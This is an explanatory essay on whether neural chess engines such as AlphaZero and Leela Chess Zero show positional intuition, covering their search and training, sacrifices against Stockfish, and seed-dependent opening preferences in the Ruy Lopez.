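# Do neural chess engines have positional intuition? How to test whether their unusual moves reflect understanding

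## What positional intuition means and how a neural engine judges a position

Chess engines are programs that play and analyse chess, and the best of them have been stronger than any human for about two decades. For most of that time, human experts wrote the rules by which an engine judged a position. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of the game and learned to judge positions by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game match in which AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. A community of developers then built Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, which *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes as an open-source re-implementation of AlphaZero that still competes at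 the highest level. Both are neural chess engines, which means they judge positions with a trained neural network, a large mathematical function whose internal numbers are adjusted little by little during training.

Suppose a neural chess engine gives up a rook for a bishop. No line of play wins the material back, but the engine wins the game forty moves later. It may have understood something about the position when it gave up the rook. Or it may have had a preference for such positions, which slightly different training would have replaced with another, and won because it was the stronger player anyway. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) records a widespread feeling in the chess world, after AlphaZero's match with Stockfish, that AlphaZero had grasped aspects of the game that people had overlooked. Testing whether that feeling is correct requires some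 chess vocabulary, an idea of what happens inside the engine, and a definition of understanding that a test result could contradict.

### Material, compensation and two kinds of sacrifice

Material is the total value of the pieces a player has left, measured in pawns. By convention, a knight or a bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Giving up a rook for a bishop therefore loses about two pawns' worth of material, though masters have never agreed on the figure, and it varies with the position. Larry Kaufman used computer research to estimate it at 1¾ pawns, or only 1¼ if the side that gave up the rook still has both its bishops. Cecil Purdy tied it to the number of pawns on the board, because rooks need open lines and pawns block them.

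A positional advantage is a lasting benefit in how the pieces stand, such as a safer king, more active pieces, or a square where a knight can settle because no enemy pawn can attack it. Players call such advantages compensation when they offset lost material. In a famous human example from the 1953 Candidates Tournament in Zurich, Tigran Petrosian, later world champion, had Black against Samuel Reshevsky and on move 25 put a rook where a bishop could take it. The move cleared a path for his knight to a strong central square, where it attacked a weak pawn. With White's bishop gone in the trade, Petrosian's defence on the light squares became almost impossible to break, and White's rooks had no open lines to use. Five moves later Reshevsky also gave up a rook for a bishop, and the game ended in a draw.

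The Austrian grandmaster Rudolf Spielmann drew the distinction that matters most here in a book of the mid-1930s. Spielmann (2015), in *The Art of Sacrifice in Chess*, a modern edition of that book, separates sham sacrifices from real ones. In a sham sacrifice a series of forced moves brings the material back with profit, or ends in checkmate. White can, for instance, take a pawn with a knight on move four of one common opening, lose the knight, and then advance a pawn that attacks two black pieces at once, so that one of them must fall. Spielmann called this an advantageous business deal. In a real sacrifice the player cannot calculate the consequences and has to rely on judgement, with a lost game as the likely price of being wrong. (His own label "positional sacrifice" belongs to one of the sham types. Present usage is the reverse: a positional sacrifice gives up material for lasting advantages,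 with no forced line that regains it.)

Whether a sacrifice is sham or real depends on how far the player can calculate, and engines calculate much further than Spielmann could. A move that looks like judgement to a human spectator may be the result of calculation. Before crediting an engine with intuition, a tester has to check that a long search finds no forced way to regain the material.

### How an AlphaZero-type engine chooses a move

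AlphaZero's network takes a position *s* and returns two outputs, which Silver and colleagues write as (**p**, *v*) = *f*(*s*). The policy head produces **p**, a probability for every legal move. The value head produces *v*, an estimate of the game's result from −1 (loss) to +1 (win), with 0 for a draw. The network computes both in one run, called a forward pass, without trying out any moves.

The engine tries out moves in a tree search, a procedure built around the network. The search runs repeated simulations, each starting at the current position and following moves explored so far. At every step, the simulation favours a move with few visits, a high probability from the policy head, and a high average value over the positions that earlier simulations reached through it. The value head then estimates the value of the position where the simulation ends, and the search adds this estimate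 to the averages for the moves along the path. Simulations visit promising moves more often, and the engine chooses its move based on the visit counts for the moves available in the current position.

Training uses the same machinery. The engine plays games against itself, and each position in them yields two targets: the share of visits **π** that the search gave to each move, and the final result *z* of the game. Training then adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to reduce the quantity

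*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term is the squared error between the value head's prediction and the game's actual result. The second is smallest when the policy head's probabilities match the search's visit counts, so the policy head learns to predict immediately what the search would take longer to find. The last term discourages large parameters.

Nothing in this formula refers to material. The older Stockfish that AlphaZero beat added up weighted features that people had written by hand, among them piece values, king safety, mobility and pawn structure. In that system, sacrificing a rook lowers the score, and other terms have to offset the loss. AlphaZero has no hand-written piece values. If its network counts pieces at all, it does so because counting them helped to predict results, so whether a sacrifice lowers its evaluation depends on what it learned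 in training.

The value head predicts how games end when the engine plays itself. This can differ from the result with perfect play, which is always a win, a draw or a loss. An estimate of +0.3 therefore describes the expected result between players who make mistakes.

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second in the match, against 70 million for Stockfish. Silver and colleagues call its selective search arguably more "human-like". Mel_OCinneide goes further in the Chess.com article *How Does AlphaZero Play Chess?*, describing an "intuition" that no earlier chess machine had developed. Since 2020 Stockfish has also used a neural network, NNUE, which has no policy head. The network is small and needs little computation to update its evaluation after each move, so the engine can still search enormous numbers of positions.

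An engine can therefore come to play a sacrifice in several ways. The policy head may give the move a high probability from the start. Or it may give the move only two per cent, but the search visits it a few times, the value head returns good estimates for the resulting positions, and the search then visits it more often. Or the estimates may be poor until the search is ten moves deep. The engine plays the same move each time, but only in some of these cases did the network favour it before any search.

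### What intuition is

The most influential psychological account treats intuition as the recognition of stored patterns, and much of its evidence comes from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that masters find good moves sooner than weaker players do, without considering more moves. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) tested a master, a strong club player and a beginner, who each looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. In middlegame positions from real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scattered at random, playing strength made no difference, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The study had only three players, but its result agreed with de Groot's earlier work. A later review, *Recall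 of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996), found that strong players do keep a small advantage on random boards.

Chase and Simon concluded that chess masters see groups of four or five related pieces as single units. Years of practice turn slow, conscious reasoning into fast perception, and good moves come to mind along with the patterns. Herbert Simon later described intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition".

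By this standard, a neural chess engine's training almost guarantees that it has intuition. Its policy head learns to predict in a single pass what the search needed many passes to work out, which is close to Chase and Simon's description of practice. Because almost any engine trained this way would qualify, knowing that one has intuition tells us little about whether a particular sacrifice was good.

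The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave intuition a larger role. He held that experts respond to the situation as a whole, without rules or deliberation, and one of his favourite examples was a grandmaster playing at speed. Montero (2019), in *Chess and the conscious mind*, disputes this, arguing that players deliberate consciously even in games where each side has one minute for all its moves. *How Fast Can You Think?* describes an experiment in which four accomplished players had to think aloud during such games. They expected talking to slow them down too much, but the experimenter never needed the five-minute games held in reserve. Four players are too few to show what experts in general do, but if Montero is right, human play doesn't isolate intuition from conscious thought, even in very fast games. The nearest substitute is to have players judge a position after a brief look, as Chassy,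 Lahaye and colleagues (2023) did in *Intuition in chess* with 63 players, from candidate masters to world-class. With an engine, the experimenter can switch off the search instead of limiting the viewing time.

Dreyfus's account fits a neural network in that nobody wrote down rules for it to follow. But Dreyfus thought of coping as something a living person does in a situation that matters to them, and a function from board positions to numbers has no such situation. Anyone who accepts that part of the account will deny that engines have intuition, whatever the experiments find.

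Neither account gives a way to tell a good hunch from a bad one. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) addresses this problem. Kahneman, a psychologist known for exposing errors of intuition, wrote it with Klein, a psychologist known for studying its successes. They agreed that reliable intuition requires an environment with valid cues, meaning regularities that predict what will happen, and enough opportunity to learn them. Fire commanders and chess masters meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks don't, because the price already reflects any public cue. People can't judge an intuition by how sure they feel, since correct and incorrect intuitions feel the same.

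AlphaZero appears to satisfy both conditions. Chess is a highly regular environment, and AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, nearly 2.9 billion samples. But Kahneman and Klein also describe "wicked" environments, in which people learn the wrong lesson from experience. In one example, an early twentieth-century physician seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them himself. Self-play carries a milder version of this risk. If the network overrates a type of attack and also fails to find the defence, the attack will succeed in its own games and the results will seem to confirm the overestimate. Exploration during training helps counter this, but self-play wins cannot rule it out.

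### Three questions that are easy to run together

The physician reached his predictions without reasoning them out, and they came true, but the signs he believed he was reading had nothing to do with why. Asking whether a chess engine has positional intuition likewise involves asking whether it judges positions without reasoning them out, whether its judgments are correct, and whether they are correct because of the features it seems to be reading. Each of these questions needs separate evidence.

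We can largely determine whether the network judges a position without calculating by turning off the tree search and examining a single forward pass. However, a network with many layers might still work through future moves internally during that pass.

It is easier to check whether an engine judges well in chess than to check judgment in most fields. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that a chess position has an ultimately verifiable truth. Endgame tablebases record that truth for positions with few pieces. For other positions, the best available substitutes are long searches and the results of many games.

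Winning does not show that a neural engine judges positions for the right reasons. A network could value Petrosian's sacrifice highly because the knight reaches a square from which nothing can chase it, or because rook sacrifices near move 25 happened to correlate with wins in its training games. Both reasons would produce the same evaluation in most positions.

Some people would say that a player has reasons for a move only if it can explain them. Socrates takes a similar view in Plato's *Gorgias*, where he says that a knack is not a craft if those who have it cannot explain what they do. Explanation does matter. A player who can say that a sacrifice works because no pawn can drive the knight away also knows when it would fail, can teach the idea to others, and can notice when a new position breaks the pattern. An AlphaZero-type engine outputs only a number and a list of probabilities, with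 no such explanation, so anyone who requires one has ruled against the engine in advance.

But people have many ordinary skills they cannot explain. A child can tell a dog from a cat without being able to say how. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in intensive care for newborns who could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test turned positive. At first the nurses could not say what they were reacting to, but researchers identified a set of cues by taking them through specific cases. Some of the cues were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The nurses presumably understood sick infants before they could explain their judgments. Explanations are also weaker evidence of understanding than they seem, because people often give inaccurate accounts of why they made a decision.

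Researchers who study animal behaviour cannot ask their subjects to explain themselves. Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, applies their methods to AlphaGo, AlphaZero's forerunner in the board game Go. The researchers give an animal a problem it has never met, rule out trial and error and inborn routines, and then vary the problem to see what the animal has understood. A crow named Betty became famous for bending a straight wire into a hook to lift out a bucket of food. Later evidence made this less impressive. Betty sometimes tried to use the end that was still straight, and wild crows of her species turned out to make hooked tools as part of their natural repertoire.

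Halina argues that, by these standards, AlphaGo has one ingredient of insight, the ability to run through scenarios before acting, but lacks the other, a general grasp of objects and causes that carries over across domains. The scenarios come from the tree search, so this verdict gives little support to the idea that the network itself has intuition. Requiring the second ingredient may also be too strict for chess, since a grandmaster's feel for a pawn structure need not help with anything else.

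I think the dispute over explanation depends on what an explanation is good for. Much of its value is in knowing what would happen if things were different, and we can test for that knowledge without words. For example, we could rearrange White's pawns so that one of them can attack Petrosian's knight, and check whether the engine still rates the sacrifice highly.

### Working definitions and what they predict

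Positional understanding can mean judgement that is based on the features that make a position good, responds correctly when those features change, and stays reliable in unfamiliar positions. An arbitrary preference is a choice between equally good moves that could have been different after another training run of the same system. Each training run trains a network in full from random starting numbers, which are generated by a different random seed each time.

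| Observation | Positional understanding predicts | Arbitrary preference predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Train a second network from a new random start | It gives the position a similar value | It may choose another move and be no weaker for it |
| Play many games from the sacrifice and many from the best alternative | Results match the engine's estimates for both moves | Results are level |
| Remove the compensation and leave the rest alone | The value falls and the sacrifice loses favour | Nothing definite |
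| Change something with no bearing on the position's worth | The value stays put | The choice may flip |
| Set up positions unlike those in training | Estimates remain accurate | Nothing definite |

The blanks in the last column are deliberate. An engine can understand a position and still choose its move arbitrarily, because when it correctly judges two moves to be equally good, it still has to play one of them. Such ties are probably common. Silver and colleagues note the general belief that perfect play in chess leads to a draw. If so, many moves in a balanced position are strictly equal under perfect play, though they may differ in how often a fallible opponent goes wrong. Anyone who claims that two moves are equally good should therefore specify the opponent they assume.

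Engines from different training runs might all make the same unsound sacrifice because self-play led to the same error in each. This case fits neither definition. Agreement between runs shows that a preference doesn't depend on the random seed, but the preference could still be wrong.

An engine's behaviour gives some evidence about why it plays a move, but two mechanisms that behave the same way in every tested position may still work differently inside. The remaining methods examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a position.

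- **Probe**: a small model trained to read a chosen piece of information, such as whether a king is exposed, from the activations. McGrath and colleagues stress that a probe shows correlation only. The information may be present while the network makes no use of it.
- **Ablation**: switching off one part of the network and observing how the output changes. A large change suggests that the network relied on that part.
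- **Activation patching**: running the network on one position while replacing some of its activations with those from another. If two boards differ only in whether a pawn can attack the knight, and moving one set of activations across also moves the evaluation, that set carries the difference.
- **Steering**: adding a chosen direction to the activations to push the network towards or away from something, for example towards treating a king as exposed, and then checking whether its preferred moves change to suit.

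## AlphaZero's long-term sacrifices against Stockfish

AlphaZero's reputation for intuition rests on games from two matches against Stockfish 8, an older version with a hand-written evaluation function. A year after the first match in 2017, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reported a second match with ten times as many games.

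| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Thinking time | One minute a move | Three hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Positions per second, AlphaZero | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Positions per second, Stockfish | 70 million | 60 million |

*AlphaZero really is that good* (McGourty, 2018) lists computer chess enthusiasts' objections to the first match. Stockfish had only one gigabyte of hash memory, where an engine stores results for positions it has already examined, and it ran on an unusual number of cores. The fixed minute per move also prevented it from saving time on easy moves to spend on hard ones.

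The second match addressed most of these objections. Stockfish managed its own time and ran in a configuration from the Top Chess Engine Championship, but still lost by 574.5 points to 425.5. AlphaZero also beat a newer development version of Stockfish and a variant with a strong opening book, a library of prepared first moves. AlphaZero won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and Stockfish came out ahead only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth.

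The two engines' hardware is still hard to compare. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, each about as fast as a high-end graphics card of the time. Stockfish could not have used such chips. The number of positions searched doesn't show which engine used more computation, because AlphaZero ran a large network on every position, while Stockfish's hand-written evaluation took little computation. But nobody seriously disputes any longer that AlphaZero was the stronger player under reasonable conditions. It is less clear what its sacrifices had to do with that strength.

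### Three sacrifices

Chess players name each square by a letter for its file, a to h from White's left, and a number for its rank, counted from White's side.

The clearest case of AlphaZero giving up a piece for lasting advantages comes from the 2017 match, in a game where it played White against the French Defence. After 29 moves, material was level and the centre was blocked. AlphaZero had given up the right to castle, the move that usually brings the king to safety, and its king stood in the middle of the board. Gserper, a grandmaster, explains in the Chess.com article *AlphaZero* that the king was safe there because the centre was so stable and Black's pieces so cramped that Black could not threaten it. This also left White free to advance on the other side.

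On move 30 AlphaZero's bishop took a pawn on g6 that another pawn defended. A knight and a bishop also came off the board, leaving AlphaZero down a bishop for one pawn. It then pushed a pawn from f4 to f6, where a second white pawn protected it and no black pawn could stop it from advancing. Stockfish's extra bishop was stuck behind its own pawns. Gserper traces this to a much earlier white pawn advance that left the bishop "pretty much dead".

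The players exchanged queens on move 39, when AlphaZero still had only one pawn for its bishop. It won a second pawn on move 42. Its king then advanced to e7 to support the f-pawn, and Stockfish resigned after move 52. Silver and colleagues report that Stockfish resigned in that match once its own evaluation had put it at least nine pawns behind for ten consecutive moves. Stockfish must therefore have rated its position as lost from about move 42, about twelve moves after the sacrifice, though it was still ahead in material.

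A second game from 2017, called "Risky rooks" in *Game Changer* (Sadler and Regan, 2019), looks just as spectacular but is weaker evidence. AlphaZero, playing White, gave up a pawn in the opening and was two pawns down by move 44. On move 45 it attacked Stockfish's queen, which retreated to h8, in the corner next to its king. Sadler, a grandmaster, found the retreat strange, but his engines also chose it when he let them analyse for six hours or more.

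- **Move 46:** AlphaZero's queen attacked a rook, and Stockfish put a knight in the way on c5.
- **Move 47:** AlphaZero took the knight with a rook, and a pawn took the rook back. By the usual piece values AlphaZero was now four pawns behind.
- **Move 48:** Its queen attacked the same rook from the other side, so Stockfish had to spend a move defending it.
- **Move 49:** AlphaZero's remaining rook landed on f6. Stockfish's queen could now move only to a square where a pawn would take it, or capture the rook and be recaptured.

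Stockfish's queen was shut in and effectively out of play. Stockfish gave it up for the rook on move 56 and resigned on move 60, so by the same rule its evaluation had collapsed by about move 50, only three moves after the sacrifice. A search through millions of positions can easily reach three moves ahead, so AlphaZero may well have calculated this sacrifice.

The third example, "Endgame class" from the 2018 match, is quieter. AlphaZero played Black, and material was level. Sadler considered Black's pawn on a3, close to the far end of the board, one of its strongest assets. He expected AlphaZero to trade a bishop for White's knight and attack the weak white pawn on a2. Instead, on move 31, AlphaZero advanced another pawn, which drove the knight to c2, where it attacked the a3 pawn. AlphaZero then gave up the a3 pawn.

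While White's knight took the a3 pawn, AlphaZero advanced another pawn down the g-file to g3. White's king could no longer get out through f2 or h2, and White's bishop had lost much of its scope. The capture on a3 had also opened the a-file for a black rook. On move 46, a bishop check closed the king's last way out, through f1 and e2. AlphaZero won back the pawn on a2 on move 50, seventeen moves after giving up its own, and Stockfish resigned on move 57 because it could not stop the c-pawn. Sadler used engines to look for a better defence and found nothing close to clear equality after the most natural alternative, on move 40.

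These games do not come with a move-by-move record of both engines' evaluations. In another published game, AlphaZero was a pawn down as White. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) paraphrases Stockfish 8's evaluation as meaning that White may have some compensation, but Black is still a pawn up. AlphaZero evaluated its compensation as more than enough. The book attributes the difference largely to AlphaZero's ability to assess the endgame that would follow.

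### How a search can choose a sacrifice

A tree search has to decide, thousands of times a second, which move to look at next. *Chess AI* (2021) gives AlphaZero's rule in full. In a position *s*, the search follows the move *a* with the highest score, where

score(*a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *C*(*s*) · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through that move so far. *P*(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the policy head gave the move at the start, *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of visits to the move, and *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to all moves together. The second term makes the search explore, and it shrinks as a move's visits add up. *C*(*s*) sets how much exploration counts:

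*C*(*s*) = log((1 + *N*(*s*) + 19,652) / 19,652) + 1.25

AlphaZero's exploration rate starts at 1.25 and grows slowly, to about 1.95 after 20,000 visits. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* gives a simpler version of the formula that uses a constant instead. When time runs out, the engine plays the most visited move.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a position offers a safe move and a sacrifice. The policy head gives the safe move a probability of 0.90 and the sacrifice 0.10. The value head rates the positions after the safe move at +0.10 on average. It rates those after the sacrifice at +0.30 on average, although the player is a piece down in all of them. *C* stays at 1.25, and the search has already visited each move once.

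| Total visits | Safe move: visits | Safe move: score | Sacrifice: visits | Sacrifice: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13 | 0.10 + 0.321 = 0.421 | 3 | 0.30 + 0.125 = 0.425 |
| 100 | 49 | 0.10 + 0.225 = 0.325 | 51 | 0.30 + 0.024 = 0.324 |
| 800 | 154 | 0.10 + 0.205 = 0.305 | 646 | 0.30 + 0.005 = 0.305 |

At first the search mostly visits the safe move, because the policy head gives it a higher probability. By the hundredth visit the sacrifice has overtaken the safe move, and after 800 visits it has about four-fifths of the total, so the engine plays it. The search never finds a line that wins the piece back. Such a line isn't necessary, because the search uses the value head's estimate instead of playing out the rest of the game. If the value head had rated the positions after the sacrifice at −0.20, the sacrifice would have received only about ten of the 800 visits, and the engine would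 not have played it.

Sadler and Regan print real figures of this kind for a 2018 game they call "Exactly how to attack". AlphaZero, with White, had given up two pawns and had two bishops against a bishop and a knight. It was about to choose its 30th move. These were the policy head's four favourites after the search had examined 64 positions:

| Move | Policy head's probability | Share of visits | Average expected score |
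|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop to d3 | 29.8% | 19.4% | 60.1% |
| Bishop to f3 | 18.8% | 13.4% | 64.5% |
| Pawn to c6 | 16.2% | 10.4% | 77.3% |
| Pawn to d5 | 10.2% | 7.5% | 87.1% |

AlphaZero rated its position at an expected score of 65.7 per cent overall, despite the two missing pawns. On this scale, 100 per cent is a certain win and 50 per cent an even game; 65.7 per cent corresponds to +0.31 on the value head's scale. The policy head ranked a bishop move first and the pawn push to d5, which opened a long diagonal towards Stockfish's king, only fourth. After about five visits, though, the push had the best average value of any move. Silver and colleagues followed the same search up to a million simulations, during which AlphaZero considered the pawn move to c6 before settling on d5.

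So the network's two outputs favoured different moves at first. If intuition means the move that comes to mind before any calculation, AlphaZero's intuition in this position was to move the bishop. Its judgement of the positions one or two moves later favoured the pawn push, but it had to search to evaluate those positions.

AlphaZero evaluates positions with its value head, not by playing out games at random. Matthew Lai of DeepMind told Sadler and Regan that the value head's estimates had made random playouts unnecessary. Many popular accounts get this wrong, including the Chess.com article by Mel_OCinneide, which describes "semi-random playouts". The method's name, Monte Carlo tree search, is misleading because older programs did finish each simulation with random moves and average the results. Early versions of AlphaGo still used such playouts. The remaining randomness in AlphaZero's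 match play comes from parallel hardware, and sometimes from variety that DeepMind added to the opening moves.

AlphaZero does take averages, though, and this affects its style. Stockfish rates a position by the best line it has found for both sides, so one badly misjudged position at the end of that line can distort the whole evaluation. Silver and colleagues argued in 2017 that averaging lets such errors cancel out. But averaging can also overrate a sacrifice, as Mel_OCinneide points out. In a tense position where only one precise line refutes the sacrifice, a search that has not yet found that line will average over many continuations that favor the sacrificing side. More visits usually correct this, since the search gradually concentrates on the opponent's best replies.

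### What players and developers meant by intuition

The best-known statement is Sadler's, in *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the 2018 results. He said that traditional engines make few obvious mistakes but can drift in positions "with no concrete and calculable solution". In his view, AlphaZero excelled in these positions, which call for "feeling", "insight" or "intuition". His claim that AlphaZero was better than other engines in such positions doesn't depend on how the program works inside, and one could test it by comparing results in calm and sharp positions.

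Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, said he was pleased that AlphaZero has a dynamic style, "much like my own!" (DeepMind, 2018). *Game changer*, Keene's (2019) review of Sadler and Regan's book, reports that they reached the same conclusion, finding AlphaZero aggressive and willing to sacrifice for the initiative while keeping its own king safe. A resemblance to Kasparov is better evidence of which moves AlphaZero plays than of why it plays them, since a program that had merely learned to favor attacking moves might look the same.

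David Silver, who led the research, told Sadler and Regan that self-play teaches AlphaZero's network to suggest better moves and judge positions more reliably, "essentially developing something akin to 'intuition'". Sadler and Regan suggest that some of the intuition may also come from the search. They think averaging over many continuations may imitate a human player who heads for a position because it feels good and works out the details later.

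Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and a strong player in his youth, called "Exactly how to attack" "like chess from another planet". In Sadler and Regan's interview *Demis Hassabis, DeepMind and AI*, he argued that people cannot learn much from an engine that wins by calculating more lines, because human brains don't work that way. But he said players could adopt some of AlphaZero's advances because they were strategic. If he is right, that is evidence against the view that AlphaZero won only by looking further ahead.

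He returned to the subject in an interview that ChessBase (2026) summarised in August. He said that the intelligence of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, belonged to the grandmasters and programmers who built it, whereas AlphaZero had learned for itself. He recalled that he could still just about compete with AlphaZero at lunchtime, but by dinner it was better than the world champion and was playing "new types of moves".

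Hassabis's account differs from the published record in some details. He describes 16 or 17 versions, each trained on a set of 100,000 games, whereas Silver and colleagues report 44 million games and a single network that was updated continually. The earlier AlphaGo Zero learned in a way closer to his description, working from one best version to the next. These differences don't affect his main point that nobody gave AlphaZero its chess knowledge, though a new type of move can still be bad.

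### How far the games support the claim

AlphaZero's low search speed impressed people, but it is easy to read too much into it. In 2017 it could still search nearly five million positions in a one-minute move, far more than any human could examine. Strong engines also don't need much computing power. In *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, Carlini (2026) ported a modern Stockfish to a 1990s desktop computer with a 200 MHz processor. It played at an estimated rating of 3300, compared with just under 2800 for Kasparov at the time. Much of the progress in chess engines since the 1990s has come from better methods for choosing which moves to analyse, which few people would call intuition.

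The famous games are also a selected sample. All ten that DeepMind published in 2017 were wins for AlphaZero, although most games in the match were draws. The 2018 release was broader, with 110 games from the main match and 100 from a match with preset openings. But the first ten in each set were Sadler's favourites, and these are the ones people replay. As an enthusiast for attacking chess, he would tend to pick brilliant sacrifices that worked.

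Silver and colleagues say only that AlphaZero sacrificed pieces for long-term advantage "in several games", and Sadler counted seven pawn sacrifices in "Exactly how to attack" alone. Neither figure shows how often AlphaZero made such sacrifices. A count of every sacrifice in all 1,000 games, with the results, would help a good deal. Even a full count would not show whether the sacrifices won the games, unless someone also played many games from the same positions with AlphaZero's second-choice move.

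Beating Stockfish 8 also doesn't show that a sacrifice was sound, because that version may have defended badly against the kind of compensation it underrated. The positions are worth checking again with newer engines. Comparing Stockfish 11 and 12 would be informative, since version 12 was the first with a neural network. If version 12 rated the bishop sacrifice on g6 as sound at a depth where version 11 rated it as unsound, the new evaluation function would be the most likely reason.

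Some evidence comes from games chosen at random rather than for their beauty. McGrath and colleagues had versions of AlphaZero saved after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps play each other, and gave the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik 100 random games from each pairing of neighbouring versions. The 16,000-step version valued pieces only crudely and lost material in exchanges. The 32,000-step version valued material well, but Kramnik thought it might underestimate the attacks and long-term sacrifices of the 64,000-step version. It also overestimated its own attacks and got into losing positions.

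If Kramnik read the games correctly, AlphaZero first learned to count pieces and later learned to judge when to give them up. People learn chess in roughly that order, and an engine that merely favored sacrifices would probably not get better at telling good ones from bad. But this was one expert's impression, and all the versions came from the same training run, so comparing them would not reveal a mistake they shared.

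A value network can also give a confident but wrong evaluation. In the Sadler and Regan interview, Hassabis says that AlphaGo sometimes rated a lost position as good in complicated fights where timing mattered over a long sequence of moves. His team called these errors "delusions". Tests before AlphaGo's 2016 match with the Go champion Lee Sedol suggested that one would occur in about one game in five. DeepMind expected to win 4–1 and did, losing one game when an unexpected move by Lee triggered a delusion. DeepMind fixed the problem in later versions.

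*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) tested a network that plays without any tree search, so no search checks its sacrifices. Strong players who reviewed its games found that it often gave up material for long-term gain and to expose the enemy king. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people online, but its estimated rating against other engines was 2299 because they were better at finding the tactical replies that refute an unsound move. In one position where the network and Stockfish disagreed, the reviewers concluded after further analysis that Stockfish was right.

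## Training runs of AlphaZero that preferred different openings

Games played by one trained network can't show which of its habits would recur in a second training run. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero from four random seeds and compared how the trained networks responded to one of the oldest openings in chess.

### Two answers to the Ruy Lopez

The opening is the Ruy Lopez, 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5. (N stands for a knight and B for a bishop, a move without a capital letter is a pawn move, and three dots mark a move as Black's.) White's knight attacks a pawn, Black's knight defends it, and White's bishop then attacks the defending knight. Black's two main replies are 3...a6, a pawn move that makes the bishop capture or retreat, and 3...Nf6, the Berlin Defence, which ignores the bishop and attacks White's own pawn. These are the policy head's probabilities after a million training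 steps:

| Training run | 3...a6 | 3...Nf6 | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% | 1.3% |

Two of the four networks strongly favoured one reply and the other two a different one. All the other legal replies together got about 5 per cent in each network.

Neither main reply loses anything by force. After 3...a6, White can take the knight and then the pawn it defended, but Black's queen wins the pawn back. In the main line of the Berlin, both sides win a pawn and trade queens by move eight. Black can no longer castle and has two pawns on one file, but keeps both bishops and has few weak points. Players long thought this slightly worse for Black, until Kramnik championed it at the top level. McGrath and colleagues, including Kramnik, now see no major theoretical difference between the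 replies. In its report on the work, ChessBase calls 3...a6 "equally good" and concludes that there is no "unique" good chess player. These judgments come from opening theory, and the probabilities alone don't show how each network valued the positions after the two replies.

The networks spread probability much more evenly across the options for White's first move. In three of the runs, the policy head's probabilities had an entropy, a measure of spread, of 2.76 to 3.02 bits, equivalent to an even choice among seven or eight of the twenty legal moves.

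### How self-play can lock in a small leaning

The policy head's training targets come from searches of 800 simulations, and an updated network is used for the self-play games every 1,000 training steps. If two moves have exactly the same average value, the search divides its visits between them roughly in proportion to the probabilities the current network gives them. The next network is therefore trained to reproduce a 70–30 split, and nothing in the search formula moves it back toward 50–50.

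A small difference in value has a much larger effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two replies start at 50 per cent each and one has a value 0.02 higher, which is one percentage point of expected score. With 800 visits and the exploration rate fixed at 1.25, the better reply gets 61 per cent of the visits. If each new network learns the previous share exactly and the values stay the same, the share rises to 70, 78, 84 and 89 per cent over the next four rounds, by which point the preference is as strong as those in the Ruy Lopez.

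Practice may create the difference. A network that plays the Berlin in most of its games trains on far more Berlin positions, so it probably learns to handle them better, and its results with the Berlin improve. The same could happen with 3...a6 in another network. This explanation fits the training procedure, though four sets of final probabilities can't confirm it.

Training also partly protects against lock-in. Self-play mixes random noise into the policy head's probabilities, with a weight of about a quarter, and picks the first thirty half-moves of each game at random in proportion to their search visits. The noise should gradually weaken a 90 per cent preference between moves that the network rates equally. A network that keeps such a preference therefore probably rates the preferred move slightly higher, so its own evaluation is a poor test of whether the two moves are equal.

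AlphaZero's early opening preferences may be especially durable because later training makes smaller adjustments to the network. Standard openings appeared between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, fell tenfold at 100,000 steps and three more times after that. But self-play can also reverse an early preference. After 1.e4 e5, AlphaZero quickly came to prefer 2.d4, then dropped it almost as quickly for 2.Nf3.

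### Aimless moves in won positions

An engine that is far ahead can also face many near-equal moves. AlphaZero's training scores a win as +1 whether it takes ten more moves or a hundred, so the value head isn't trained to rate a quicker win higher. Extra material makes little difference either. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) points out that an eleventh extra pawn doesn't help a player who is already ten ahead. If twenty moves all have values between 0.98 and 0.99, small errors in the network's estimates can decide which one it plays.

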